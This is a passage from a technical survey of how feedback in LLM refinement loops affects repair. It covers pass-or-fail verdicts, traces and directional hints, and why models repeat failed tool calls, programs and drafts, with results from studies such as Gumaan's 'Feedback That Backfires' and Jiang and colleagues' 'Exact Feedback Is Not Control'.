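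The loop could not provide a trace for LiveCodeBench's hidden tests, but the trace hardly helped even on the public tests, where the share of problems passed was 27.8% without it and 28.5% with it. The study attributes this to contest programs more often using the wrong algorithm, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues, though the study did not label the causes of failure either.

With a trace for every failed test, the model repaired 261 of the BigCodeBench failures, 38 fewer than with a single trace. It also used more tokens. Feedback that makes each call to the model ρ times as long saves tokens overall only if it cuts the number of calls by more than 1 − 1/ρ. A single trace made calls about 15% longer on BigCodeBench, so it had to cut the number of calls by more than 13% to save tokens, and it cut them by 16%. Tracing every failed test made calls 50% longer but cut their number by only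 15%, when it needed to cut more than a third.

### How far a bare verdict goes

For some tasks, most of the benefit of feedback comes from learning whether an attempt was right. *GraphInstruct* (2026) tested this by having GPT-4o-mini generate graphs (networks of points and links) that had to meet a list of constraints. The model's quality score was 0.749 when it retried without any check and 0.795 when it received a pass-or-fail verdict. Naming the kind of constraint that failed added 0.008, and giving the expected and observed values for each constraint added another 0.008. The verdict therefore provided about three quarters of the total gain. Some of the verdict's benefit may come from knowing when to stop, since retrying without a check can spoil a graph that was already correct.

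*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), which repeated an earlier comparison of feedback types, found a similarly small advantage for detailed feedback. Test results gave the highest overall success rate after one repair, at 66.6%, close to the 65.0% in the original study. But simple feedback was competitive overall and did slightly better on HumanEval.

Newer and much stronger models do not always benefit even from being told whether their answer is correct. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition they learned only that their answer had been saved, and in the other they learned whether it was correct. A trajectory counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct.

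On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25.2 points with verdicts and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, it added 16.0 points with verdicts and 12.7 without. Verdicts had no significant effect on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench, although FrontierMath had only 12 problems, too few to detect a modest effect.

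The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam makes sense because the models had no tools there and could not easily check their own answers. A verdict of "wrong" also gives a confident model a reason to try something else. The experiment did not include more detailed feedback, such as a trace, so it can't show whether that would keep these models closer to their last attempt.

### Detail that locates a mistake

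Detail helps most when part of the attempt is sound and the feedback shows where the rest goes wrong. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4 on 100 instances of each of four puzzles, with a program that checked every answer reliably:

- In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves that stacks blocks in a required arrangement.
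- Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions and objects renamed to hide what they mean.
- In graph colouring, the model colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
- In the Game of 24, it combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.

The loop ran for up to 15 rounds and kept all earlier answers and feedback in the prompt. The table gives the number of instances solved out of 100.

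| Task | One answer | Loop: pass or fail | Loop: first error | Loop: all errors | 15 independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | n/a | 28 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback makes very little difference. This holds for three of the puzzles, but in Blocksworld, telling the model its first error raised the score from 60 to 87, far too large an increase to be chance.

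This may be because an error in a Blocksworld plan leaves useful work intact. The feedback identifies the first impossible move and the condition it violates. All the moves before it are possible, so the model can often keep them and rework the rest. In graph colouring, by contrast, recolouring one point to fix a clash can cause a new clash with another neighbour.

Locating the error isn't always enough to help a model correct it. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld and equally precise feedback, but the detail did not help GPT-4, presumably because it couldn't use feedback about a broken condition when the names no longer meant anything to it.

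On each of the three puzzles where the study tried both, the model did slightly worse with a list of all its errors than with only the first error. No single gap is convincing, but all three are consistent with the finding that one trace worked better than many. With 25 samples, independent sampling beat the loop on every puzzle except Blocksworld. It also took less compute per attempt, because its prompt did not grow.

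Showing the model where the fault is can also help with programs. In *FLARE* (2026), adding a line flagged as suspicious by a diagnostic model to the execution feedback raised GPT-4o-mini's success from 50.3% to 54.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 53.8% to 58.5% on BigCodeBench. When the loop could search among ten candidates, the gains grew to 6.9 and 10.2 points. This suggests that detail doesn't always reduce useful variety, because if it did, its advantage should have shrunk with a larger search. One marked line is much shorter than an LDB trace, and the model doesn't have to find the faulty block itself.

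The LiveCodeBench gain also casts doubt on the claim that detailed feedback cannot help on contest problems. At least for GPT-4o-mini, a change near a particular line must be enough to fix some failures on these problems.

When several components work together, a trace can show which one failed. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises a harness, the software around a model. On a synthetic text-classification task, the system's best accuracy was 41.0% when given only scores and 57.0% when given full traces. Scores with a written summary gave 34.9%, so extra text did not help by itself. *MoMHa* suggests that the summaries hid which call to the model had caused the failure, while the traces made a targeted fix possible.

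### Detail in text editing

Most of the early evidence for detailed feedback comes from writing and translation, where a small change is often the right one. For *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) trained a model to mark errors in a text and label each one's type and severity. Google's PaLM 2 then revised the text using either this feedback or a simpler kind.

The gain depended on the task. For answers to long-form questions, a measure of overlap with reference answers rose from 21.6 with a simple notice of errors to 26.1 with detailed marks. For summaries, it rose from 29.1 to 30.5. Translation gained only 0.2 points on each of the four test sets, partly because many translations had no marked errors and so stayed the same. Among English-to-German translations that did have marked errors, human raters preferred the revision made with detailed feedback in 34% of cases, preferred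 the one made with the simple notice in 18%, and had no preference in the rest.

A translation with one wrong word is mostly correct, so there is little reason to start again. But a series of small improvements can still get stuck, and Xu and colleagues dealt with this separately from the feedback. They used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse version in order to reach a better one later. The chance of accepting a revision is

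p = min(1, exp((s_new − s_old) / (nT)))

where s is the quality score, T is a temperature that falls over time, and n is a scaling constant. An improvement always passes. With their settings of n = 4 and a starting temperature of 0.8, a revision that scores one point worse, the weight of one minor error, has a 73% chance of passing. A revision that scores five points worse, the weight of a major error, has a 21% chance. As the temperature falls, both chances shrink.

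Raters compared English-to-German translations after five rounds of either annealing or a search that accepted only improvements. They preferred the annealed version in 31% of cases and the other version in 22%. Annealing helped with both simple and detailed feedback. A loop can therefore give the model precise feedback for its next edit and still allow exploration through the rule that decides which version to keep.

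### Detail that gives a direction

Feedback can also indicate which way to move. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cup of coffee. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional because it implies that the next cup should be cooler. A complaint that the temperature is "not quite right" is non-directional because it identifies what to change but not whether to raise or lower it, while a score indicates neither what to change nor in which direction.

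They tested the difference by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to minimise mathematical functions that the models could not see. The model chose two numbers, learned the function's value there and chose again, for up to ten steps. One of the functions was the Booth function:

J(x, y) = (x + 2y − 7)² + (2x + y − 5)²

The function's lowest value is 0, at x = 1 and y = 3. Suppose the model tries x = 1 and y = 1 and gets a score of 20. The score alone doesn't show where to go next. Non-directional feedback identifies one number to change, here y, based on a comparison of the slopes (−16 for x and −20 for y). Directional feedback gives the slopes themselves, so the model also learns that increasing y will lower the result. The slopes are only a local guide, since they also suggest increasing x, which already has the right value.

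Both models did better with feedback than with scores alone, and with feedback their final answers came about as close to the minimum as those of gradient descent, a standard optimisation method. When no directional feedback was available, a model could generate a weaker substitute by studying the earlier attempts and their scores, and this also gave better results than scores alone.

These tasks favour small steps, because nearby points usually have similar values and the slope shows which way is better. The prompt also included an instruction not to repeat an earlier choice and a warning of a penalty for doing so, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the models would otherwise have repeated themselves. Nie and colleagues used similar feedback for poems with a fixed number of syllables per line, where a line with eight syllables instead of seven needs one fewer. Their system improved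 over successive rounds, but it also rejected any new prompt that lowered the score, so the improvement did not come from directional feedback alone.

Programs rarely have such a slope. A failed test shows that the coin program's answer is too high, but not which change to the code would lower it. Directional feedback would be advice to switch to a table of stored answers, and neither tests nor traces contain that advice.

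Feedback from someone who knows the solution can help even on hard problems. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared telling models only that their answer was wrong with giving them comments from GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. After up to ten attempts, three Llama models scored 26.7 to 33.3 points higher with the comments on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and 6.6 to 13.1 points higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These gains are much larger than any difference between the four kinds of feedback on CodeContests, where even the most detailed trace could describe only the failed program.

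## Why does a model repeat an attempt it has been told failed?

After a failure, a refinement loop usually adds the failed attempt and a message about what went wrong to the prompt. The message gives the model a reason to write something else, but including the attempt may make the model more likely to repeat it, because language models tend to copy text already in the prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the two effects separately in small models that call software tools and repair programs.

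### Corrective gain

Suppose a model has to look up a colleague and writes `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the correct name for the argument is `name`. The tool returns an error. Gumaan compares the probability that the model writes this exact call before the failure with the probability that it writes the same call again afterwards. The difference is the corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, e)

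Here π is the model, a is the failed call, C is the prompt before the attempt, and e is the error message. A positive G means the record of the failure made the call less likely, as intended, and a negative G means it made the call more likely.

The unit of G is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. One nat corresponds to multiplying a probability by e, or about 2.72. If the chance of writing the call rises from 1% to 4%, G is log 0.01 − log 0.04, or −1.39 nats. In terms of odds, the call goes from 1 to 99 to 1 to 24, so the odds also rise about fourfold. (For likely events the odds rise faster than the probability.)

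G combines the effect of having the call in the prompt with the effect of marking it as failed. To separate them, Gumaan replaces the error message with a neutral reply, n, such as "Call recorded.", which does not reveal whether the call worked:

copying term = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C, a, e) − log π(a | C, a, n)

When we add the two terms, the neutral reply cancels out and leaves log π(a | C, a, e) − log π(a | C), which is −G.

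For example, suppose the neutral reply raises the chance of the call from 1% to 6%, while the error message raises it only to 4%. The copying term is log 6, or 1.79, and the meaning term is log(4/6), or −0.41. Their sum is log 4, or 1.39. The call is less likely after the error message than after the neutral reply, but the model is still four times as likely to write it as before the attempt.

A clearer error message or a better model might fix the repetition if the meaning term causes it, but if the copying term does, the loop has to change what the prompt contains or what the model can write.

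### Results for constructed mistakes

The study covered six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models made tool calls in a simulated office with twelve tools for managing things such as files, contacts and calendars. Three of the models also repaired short Python programs from the MBPP benchmark, using the Python interpreter's output as feedback.

A script, not the models, produced the mistakes. It took a correct call or program and broke it in a set way, for example by renaming an argument or flipping a comparison, so that every model faced the same failures. Gumaan then calculated the probability of each text without sampling any output.

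In tool calling, G was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token, so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely. Multiplied over a call of about 17 tokens, that made the whole call tens of millions of times as likely. Most of these calls were extremely unlikely to begin with, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds. The per-token figure for program repair was about the same.

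The results are easier to interpret as a comparison among four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but it gained only 4.30 nats.

Copying accounted for 83% of the effect in tool calling. The meaning term accounted for the rest, so marking the call as failed made the model slightly more likely to repeat it, perhaps because the error message mentions the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the meaning term was slightly negative, which shows that the models did respond to the interpreter's output, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large.

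A higher probability doesn't always change what the model writes. At temperature zero, the models would have repeated the failed tool call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases. The rate was 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

### Does a more detailed message help?

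Gumaan also tested SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B on transcripts that presented the same failed call in different ways. The table compares each version with the standard transcript, which contains the call and an ordinary error message.

| Change to the transcript | Change in log-probability of repeating | Probability of repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name of the error category | −0.28 | × 0.76 |
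| Fuller message with a hint for the correction | −0.20 | × 0.82 |
| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 | × 1.07 |
| Message quotes the failed call | +0.71 | × 2.0 |
| The same call has failed twice | +3.33 | × 28 |
| The same call has failed three times | +4.03 | × 56 |
| Description of the failure instead of the call | −16.37 | ÷ 13 million |
| Only a note that an attempt failed | −18.62 | ÷ 122 million |

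The first three changes are small enough to be chance. The fuller message named the argument the model should have used but had no clear effect on repetition. This agrees with Verma's finding that real test output made small models' attempts only slightly more similar than a bare failure notice did. Detail may still be useful, because a hint could help the model find the right call without making the wrong one less likely.

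Quoting the failed call puts a second copy of it in the prompt. This clearly encouraged copying in SmolLM2-135M, where the effect was 1.31 nats, but the 0.10-nat effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B could be chance. Detailed feedback could also encourage copying, since Python error messages often quote the faulty line and a debugger trace may reprint much of a program. However, larger Qwen2.5 models resubmitted identical programs less often when they received their failing programs annotated with intermediate values, so the small models' result may not apply to larger ones.

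Removing the call from the transcript eliminated nearly all of the effect, even when the note that replaced it contained no diagnosis. Gumaan also tested a transcript in which a different wrong call had failed instead. This reduced the log-probability of the original call by 13.71 nats compared with the standard transcript, so most of the effect came from the specific text of the failed call. The reduction would probably have been larger if the two calls had shared fewer tokens.

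### Letting the model make its own calls

To test whether these changes help in practice, Gumaan ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks with six versions of the harness, which differed in how they handled a failed call. The model chose its own calls at temperature zero and had at most six steps per task. A run counted as ending in a loop if it used all its steps and had repeated an action.

| Harness | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
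|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Standard, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Failed call and message deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Description instead of the failed call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Standard, with failed calls blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description, with failed calls blocked | 7% | 4% | 33% |

The software blocks repeated calls while the model is writing them. When the model's latest tokens match all but the last token of a failed call, the software sets the probability of that last token to zero. It cannot forbid the first token instead, because a corrected call often starts the same way. A few repeats still got through, all malformed text that the tools could not read as a call.

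Deleting the failure was the worst option because it restored the exact prompt that had led to the failed call, so at temperature zero the model wrote the same call again. The 80% repeat rate is close to the highest possible in runs this short, because if a model makes the same failed call five times, only the last four count as repeats.

At a higher temperature, deleting the failed attempt would be independent sampling, which often matches or beats a refinement loop in small models. The result is therefore a reason for caution about deterministic retries, but it is weak evidence about fresh attempts in general.

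Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. The success rate stayed at 42% with blocking and fell to 33% with descriptions, a difference of only two tasks out of 24. One passage of the paper describes this drop as a rise. The instruction not to repeat was associated with four more solved tasks, but its effect on repetition could have been due to chance, so the reason for the gain is unclear.

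The model did not improve partly because repetition was not its main problem. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose instead of a tool call, for example stating that it had cancelled a meeting without using the cancellation tool. Another 5% were calls that exceeded the 32-token limit.

The model could also avoid an exact repeat without fixing the mistake. In one task it had to save a converted distance to a file, and it wrote the content as `str(54.6806)`, which the harness could not parse. With the standard transcript, it repeated this call in all five remaining steps. With blocking, it kept the faulty part and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Most of these calls counted as new under exact matching, but the model never tried a different solution.

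### Constructed mistakes and the model's own

Deleting the record of a failure increased repetition in the free runs, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that the record makes repetition more likely. The results differ because the mistakes in the earlier measurement came from a script and were mostly calls that the models were unlikely to write. In a free run, the failed call is the one to which the model gave the highest probability, so that probability can fall much further than it can rise.

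*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested both kinds of mistake in eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The models played Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), Connect Four and Othello. For mistakes constructed by a script or drawn at random, G was −1.38 nats per token. For failing moves among a model's own top three choices, G was +1.34, so the record made those moves less likely.

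The next table groups the moves by their probability before the attempt and shows how often the model would have written the failed move at temperature zero.

| Probability of the move before the attempt | Before the failure | After the standard record | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Writing a move into the transcript seems to pull its probability towards a common level, however likely the move was before. If two moves differed in log-probability by 5 nats per token before the failure, they differed by only about 0.9 nats afterwards, so the ratio of their per-token probabilities shrank from about 148 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. A description that left out the move preserved about three quarters of the original difference.

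This explains why descriptions have mixed results. They stop the model from copying a move it would not otherwise have made, but they also preserve more of its existing preference for a bad move. Gumaan did not plan this analysis in advance, and any change to the prompt would probably weaken the link with the earlier probabilities a little. But the difference between the two records is large, and both cover the same failure.

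Even among likely moves, 38% would still have been repeats with the standard record. Copying and the model's remaining preference for the move may each account for part of this. Training can strengthen such preferences by concentrating the model's probability on a few outputs.

The effect also varied between the eight models. On the constructed mistakes, G was clearly negative for four of them and positive (+0.66) for Llama-3.2-1B. A version of OLMo 2 1B that had only been through initial pretraining already had a negative G, which suggests that models learn this kind of copying in pretraining.

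When two of the models played freely at temperature zero, deleting failures was again the worst option. On average, 94% of failed moves were exact repeats, compared with 72% under the standard transcript and 75% with descriptions. Blocking failed moves reduced exact repeats to 3%, but the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another, so the share of all moves that were illegal fell only from 81% to 79%.

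### Do failed attempts contaminate later ones?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, studies the same problem through success rates. Yang assumes that a task has T steps and that each step goes wrong with probability ε₀ on the first attempt. On later attempts the error rate rises to ε₁, because the earlier failure is still in the prompt and contaminates the new attempt. The first attempt then succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and each later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

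1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Yang applied this to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts were independent and every issue equally hard, the rate after three would be 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%, which is 17.4 points above the actual rate. Assuming eight steps per task, Yang calculates that the error rate per step rose about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

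The close fit is weak evidence for contamination, because Yang chose p₁ to make the formula return 81.2%. A simpler explanation for the gap is that some issues are much harder than others. If an agent could always solve 76.1% of the issues and never solve the rest, extra attempts would not solve any more, even with a clean prompt each time.

Yang's other data show how large the effect of differences in task difficulty can be. USEagent, which starts each attempt afresh, solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, while the independence formula predicts 86.7% for five. For OpenHands, which also starts each attempt afresh, the formula's prediction was 34.9 points too high. Both gaps are about twice as large as Verdent's, even though neither agent had earlier failures in its prompt. Yang attributes both gaps to differences in task difficulty but does not adjust the Verdent estimate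 for them.

Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry. This always helps in the formula because Yang assumes that a cleared attempt is independent of earlier attempts and has the original chance of success. A retry at temperature zero breaks that assumption, as Gumaan's deletion results show. A fairer test would run the same agent on the same failed tasks with and without the earlier attempt in the prompt, at the same nonzero temperature.

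### When false reports reduced repetition

In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), a model did better on a mechanical puzzle when some of its feedback was false. The puzzle had four movable parts, some of which locked others in place. The model had to work out these dependencies and move a target part within 20 steps.

In a simulation, GPT-4o received a text description of the parts after each move. The experimenters reversed the reported outcome of some moves without changing the puzzle. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the trials. Its success rate peaked at 2.85 times that level when 40% of the reported outcomes were false, and declined when more were false.

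Repetition was less common when some of the reported outcomes were false. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions appeared more than once in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reported outcomes were accurate, and the share was about 26% lower when 40% of them were false.

They suggest that accurate feedback can keep a model repeating the same action. When a part does not move, the next description is the same as the last one, so little in the prompt would lead the model to choose differently. A false report at least changes the prompt. The repetition resembles the problem with deleted failures, although here the earlier actions remained in the history.

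The evidence does not show that fewer loops caused the higher success rate. Solved trials end early, leaving fewer actions in which a loop could appear, so there would be some correlation even if loops had no effect on success. Each noise level also had only 30 trials.

The benefit suggests that GPT-4o makes poor use of accurate reports. A report that is false half the time contains no information about the outcome, and one that is false 40% of the time contains at most 0.03 bits out of a possible 1. Comparing GPT-4o with an agent that picks parts at random would show how much of the improvement came from less repetitive choices.

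### Larger models

Within the SmolLM2 family, Gumaan's tool-calling effect weakened from −1.21 nats per token at 135 million parameters to −0.71 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to the total effect in all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan rejects this figure as a prediction because leaving out a single model moves it to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

Tests on larger models have measured accuracy and similarity instead of corrective gain. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asked them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on selected AIME 2025 mathematics problems.

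| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 |

The strongest models' scores fell much less than GPT-OSS-20B's. On the selected AIME 2024 problems, seeing a wrong solution had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro's score and lowered GPT-5's by only 0.6 points. The two sets contained just 13 and 10 problems, so the small losses are uncertain. The wrong solutions shown to GPT-5 and Gemini came from other models, so this did not test how they respond to their own failures.

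Even when the models were told that the solution was wrong, their accuracy on most of the benchmarks tested was well below what it was without that solution. Some models recovered when they had correctly identified the solution as wrong themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

The influence also went beyond exact wording. In the Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues represented each answer as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. When the model had seen a wrong solution, its answers were closer to that solution than answers written without seeing one, even when the prompt labelled the solution as wrong. Blocking the exact text of a failed attempt would not prevent this copying, because a model can reuse a method in new words.

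When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, while a majority vote over independent samples became more accurate. This setup is closer to an ordinary refinement loop because the earlier answers were the model's own.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models performed much worse when the prompt contained a wrong answer that wasn't marked as wrong. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding problems. In tests with smaller models, increasing the number of repeated mistakes in the conversation from one to five lowered performance further. Like Gumaan's neutral reply, this setup measures the effect of an uncorrected attempt in the prompt, so it can't show how much an error message would have helped.

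Written reasoning before each answer may protect against some of these effects. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models, including larger ones, make more mistakes on long tasks after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The models in Cheng and colleagues' study also reasoned before answering but still lost accuracy. This may be because their prompts contained a complete wrong solution to the current problem, whereas the mistakes in the long tasks came from earlier turns.

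## Does complete and correct feedback end the repetition?

Complete and correct feedback nearly ends the repetition for the strongest models, at least where a program can check the work. Many weaker models resubmit a draft that has already failed, even when the feedback lists every remaining error. The clearest evidence comes from *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, in which Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models writing tasks with strict requirements. A program generated the feedback using the same rules that decided success, so it was never wrong or incomplete.

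The study had 480 tasks in each of three families:

- Exact-length tasks ask for a text with an exact number of words, from 10 to 500, that includes three to five given words or phrases.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, to stand at given positions or to end given sentences.
- Compositional tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

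Each model wrote a first draft and up to eight revisions. The prompt kept all its earlier drafts and the feedback on them.

### A word count in the loop

Suppose the task is to write a 60-word notice that includes "harbour", "ferry" and "Sunday". A trajectory might begin like this:

| Draft | Words | Missing | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 68 | Nothing | Delete 8 words |
| Revision 1 | 63 | Nothing | Delete 3 words |
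| Revision 2 | 59 | "ferry" | Add 1 word and restore "ferry" |
| Revision 3 (same text as revision 1) | 63 | Nothing | Delete 3 words |

If d is the number of words above the target and a is the change in length that the model makes, then

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + aₜ

A correction is exact when aₜ = −dₜ. Here the first error is +8, but the model changes the length by −5, leaving an error of +3. After revision 2, the model only had to put "ferry" back in to finish the task. Instead it returned to a draft that had already failed, which makes revision 3 a recurrence. If the model kept switching between these two drafts until the end, the trajectory would end in a cycle.

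### Success with exact feedback

The table shows success rates in percent for nine of the 19 models. The last column is the mean of the three final rates.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
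| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.2 | 10.4 | 26.3 | 62.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol rarely hit the exact length with its first draft, so almost all of its 99.6% success rate came from the feedback loop. Extra attempts alone can't explain the rise. Nine independent drafts with an average success rate of 5.2% would include a correct one at most 38% of the time, and less often if some tasks are harder than others. For Qwen3 14B, the same calculation gives at most 19%, which is more than the 15.6% it reached with feedback, so it might have done just as well with fresh drafts.

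Model size explains little of the spread. Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, and had a slightly higher mean than Llama 3.1 70B. Written reasoning may explain some of it. Jiang and colleagues ran 12 of the models on their own machines, including all the Qwen3 models, and switched reasoning off where they could. In the work on long tasks, reasoning protected Qwen3 models from the effects of their own earlier mistakes, so it might have helped them here too.

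Some models were still improving when the loop stopped. On exact-length tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 29 points between the fourth and eighth revisions. Jiang and colleagues also continued 144 failed trajectories from six smaller models for up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 ran out of space in the prompt, and the remaining 113 still failed.

### The same draft in different hands

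A model that starts with a better draft has less to correct. To rule this out as the cause of the gaps, Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models revise the same first drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Each cell gives Llama 3.1 8B's success rate, then the other model's.

| Other model | Starting from Llama's drafts | Starting from the other model's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2% and 17.1% | 84.6% and 15.8% |
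| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% and 33.8% | 81.2% and 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2% and 12.9% | 85.4% and 8.3% |

The gaps stayed large whichever model had written the draft, so they come from the revision step. Prompt format could still explain part of the gaps, because each model used its own chat format. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.0% of exact-length tasks in its own chat format but only 47.7% in plain text.

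Tests of single edits show where the weaker revisers fail. Jiang and colleagues used a fixed set of texts and varied only the requested change in length, from 1 to 50 words longer or shorter. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so only 47.4% of the time, and left the word count unchanged 49.8% of the time. When the word count doesn't change, the next round of feedback repeats the same request, so the model gets almost no new information.

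Qwen3 8B does seem to encode whether the text is too long or too short. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to write. The classifier identified the direction of the error with 88.0% accuracy for both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't prove that either model uses the information when it writes, but it suggests that Qwen3 has more difficulty making the edit than interpreting the feedback.

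### Repetition among the failures

Failed trajectories contained at least one exact repeat in 84.8% of exact-length cases, 78.7% of lexical cases and 90.2% of compositional cases. The table shows the percentage of failed trajectories that ended in each way.

| Pattern | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a fixed point | 55.4 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| Ends in a cycle | 13.6 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
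| Other repetition | 15.8 | 21.2 | 10.7 |
| No repetition | 15.2 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

These rates cover only failed trajectories. Compositional tasks have the highest recurrence rate but the fewest failures, so trajectories that both failed and repeated a draft make up 21% of all compositional trajectories, compared with 49% for exact length and 41% for lexical tasks. The pooled rates also mostly reflect the weaker models, since the 12 models that Jiang and colleagues ran themselves account for 88% of the exact-length failures.

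Counting repeats per revision gives a fairer comparison because it includes trajectories that later succeed. Over the first four revisions of the exact-length tasks, Qwen3 14B returned an earlier draft 67.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models fail without repeating themselves much. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B returned an earlier draft only 6.8% of the time but solved only 12.3% of the tasks.

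The 12 models also ran at temperature zero, which makes exact repeats more likely. More randomness might have reduced the repetition, but it probably would not have raised the success rate. When Jiang and colleagues reran 60 tasks with random sampling, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate went from 83.3% to an average of 83.9%, and Qwen3 14B's fell from 18.3% to 13.3%.

### Does repetition cause failure?

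Trajectories that repeat themselves early seldom succeed later. Jiang and colleagues checked which of the exact-length trajectories still unsolved after the fourth revision succeeded by the eighth. After adjusting for the current error, earlier progress, the model and several other differences, they found that the odds of success for a trajectory that had only repeated itself were 0.047 times the odds for one without repeats. If a trajectory without repeats had a 40% chance of success, or odds of 2 to 3, the chance for the repetitive one would be about 3%.

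This does not show that repetition causes failure. A model that can't work out the right edit may repeat itself and fail for the same reason, and no adjustment fully captures how hard a task is for a particular model. In another experiment, they replaced the last 11 layers of Gemma 2 9B with layers from the version not yet trained to follow instructions. The share of trajectories with a repeat fell by 38.5 points, but success also fell, by 22.9 points. Such a crude change damages much else in the model, but it shows that drafts can become more varied without getting better.

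### Removing the earlier dialogue

When a model returns an old draft, the prompt for the next revision contains at least two copies of it. Extra copies made further copying more likely in Gumaan's small models. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested whether a model would stop repeating itself if the loop removed the earlier dialogue.

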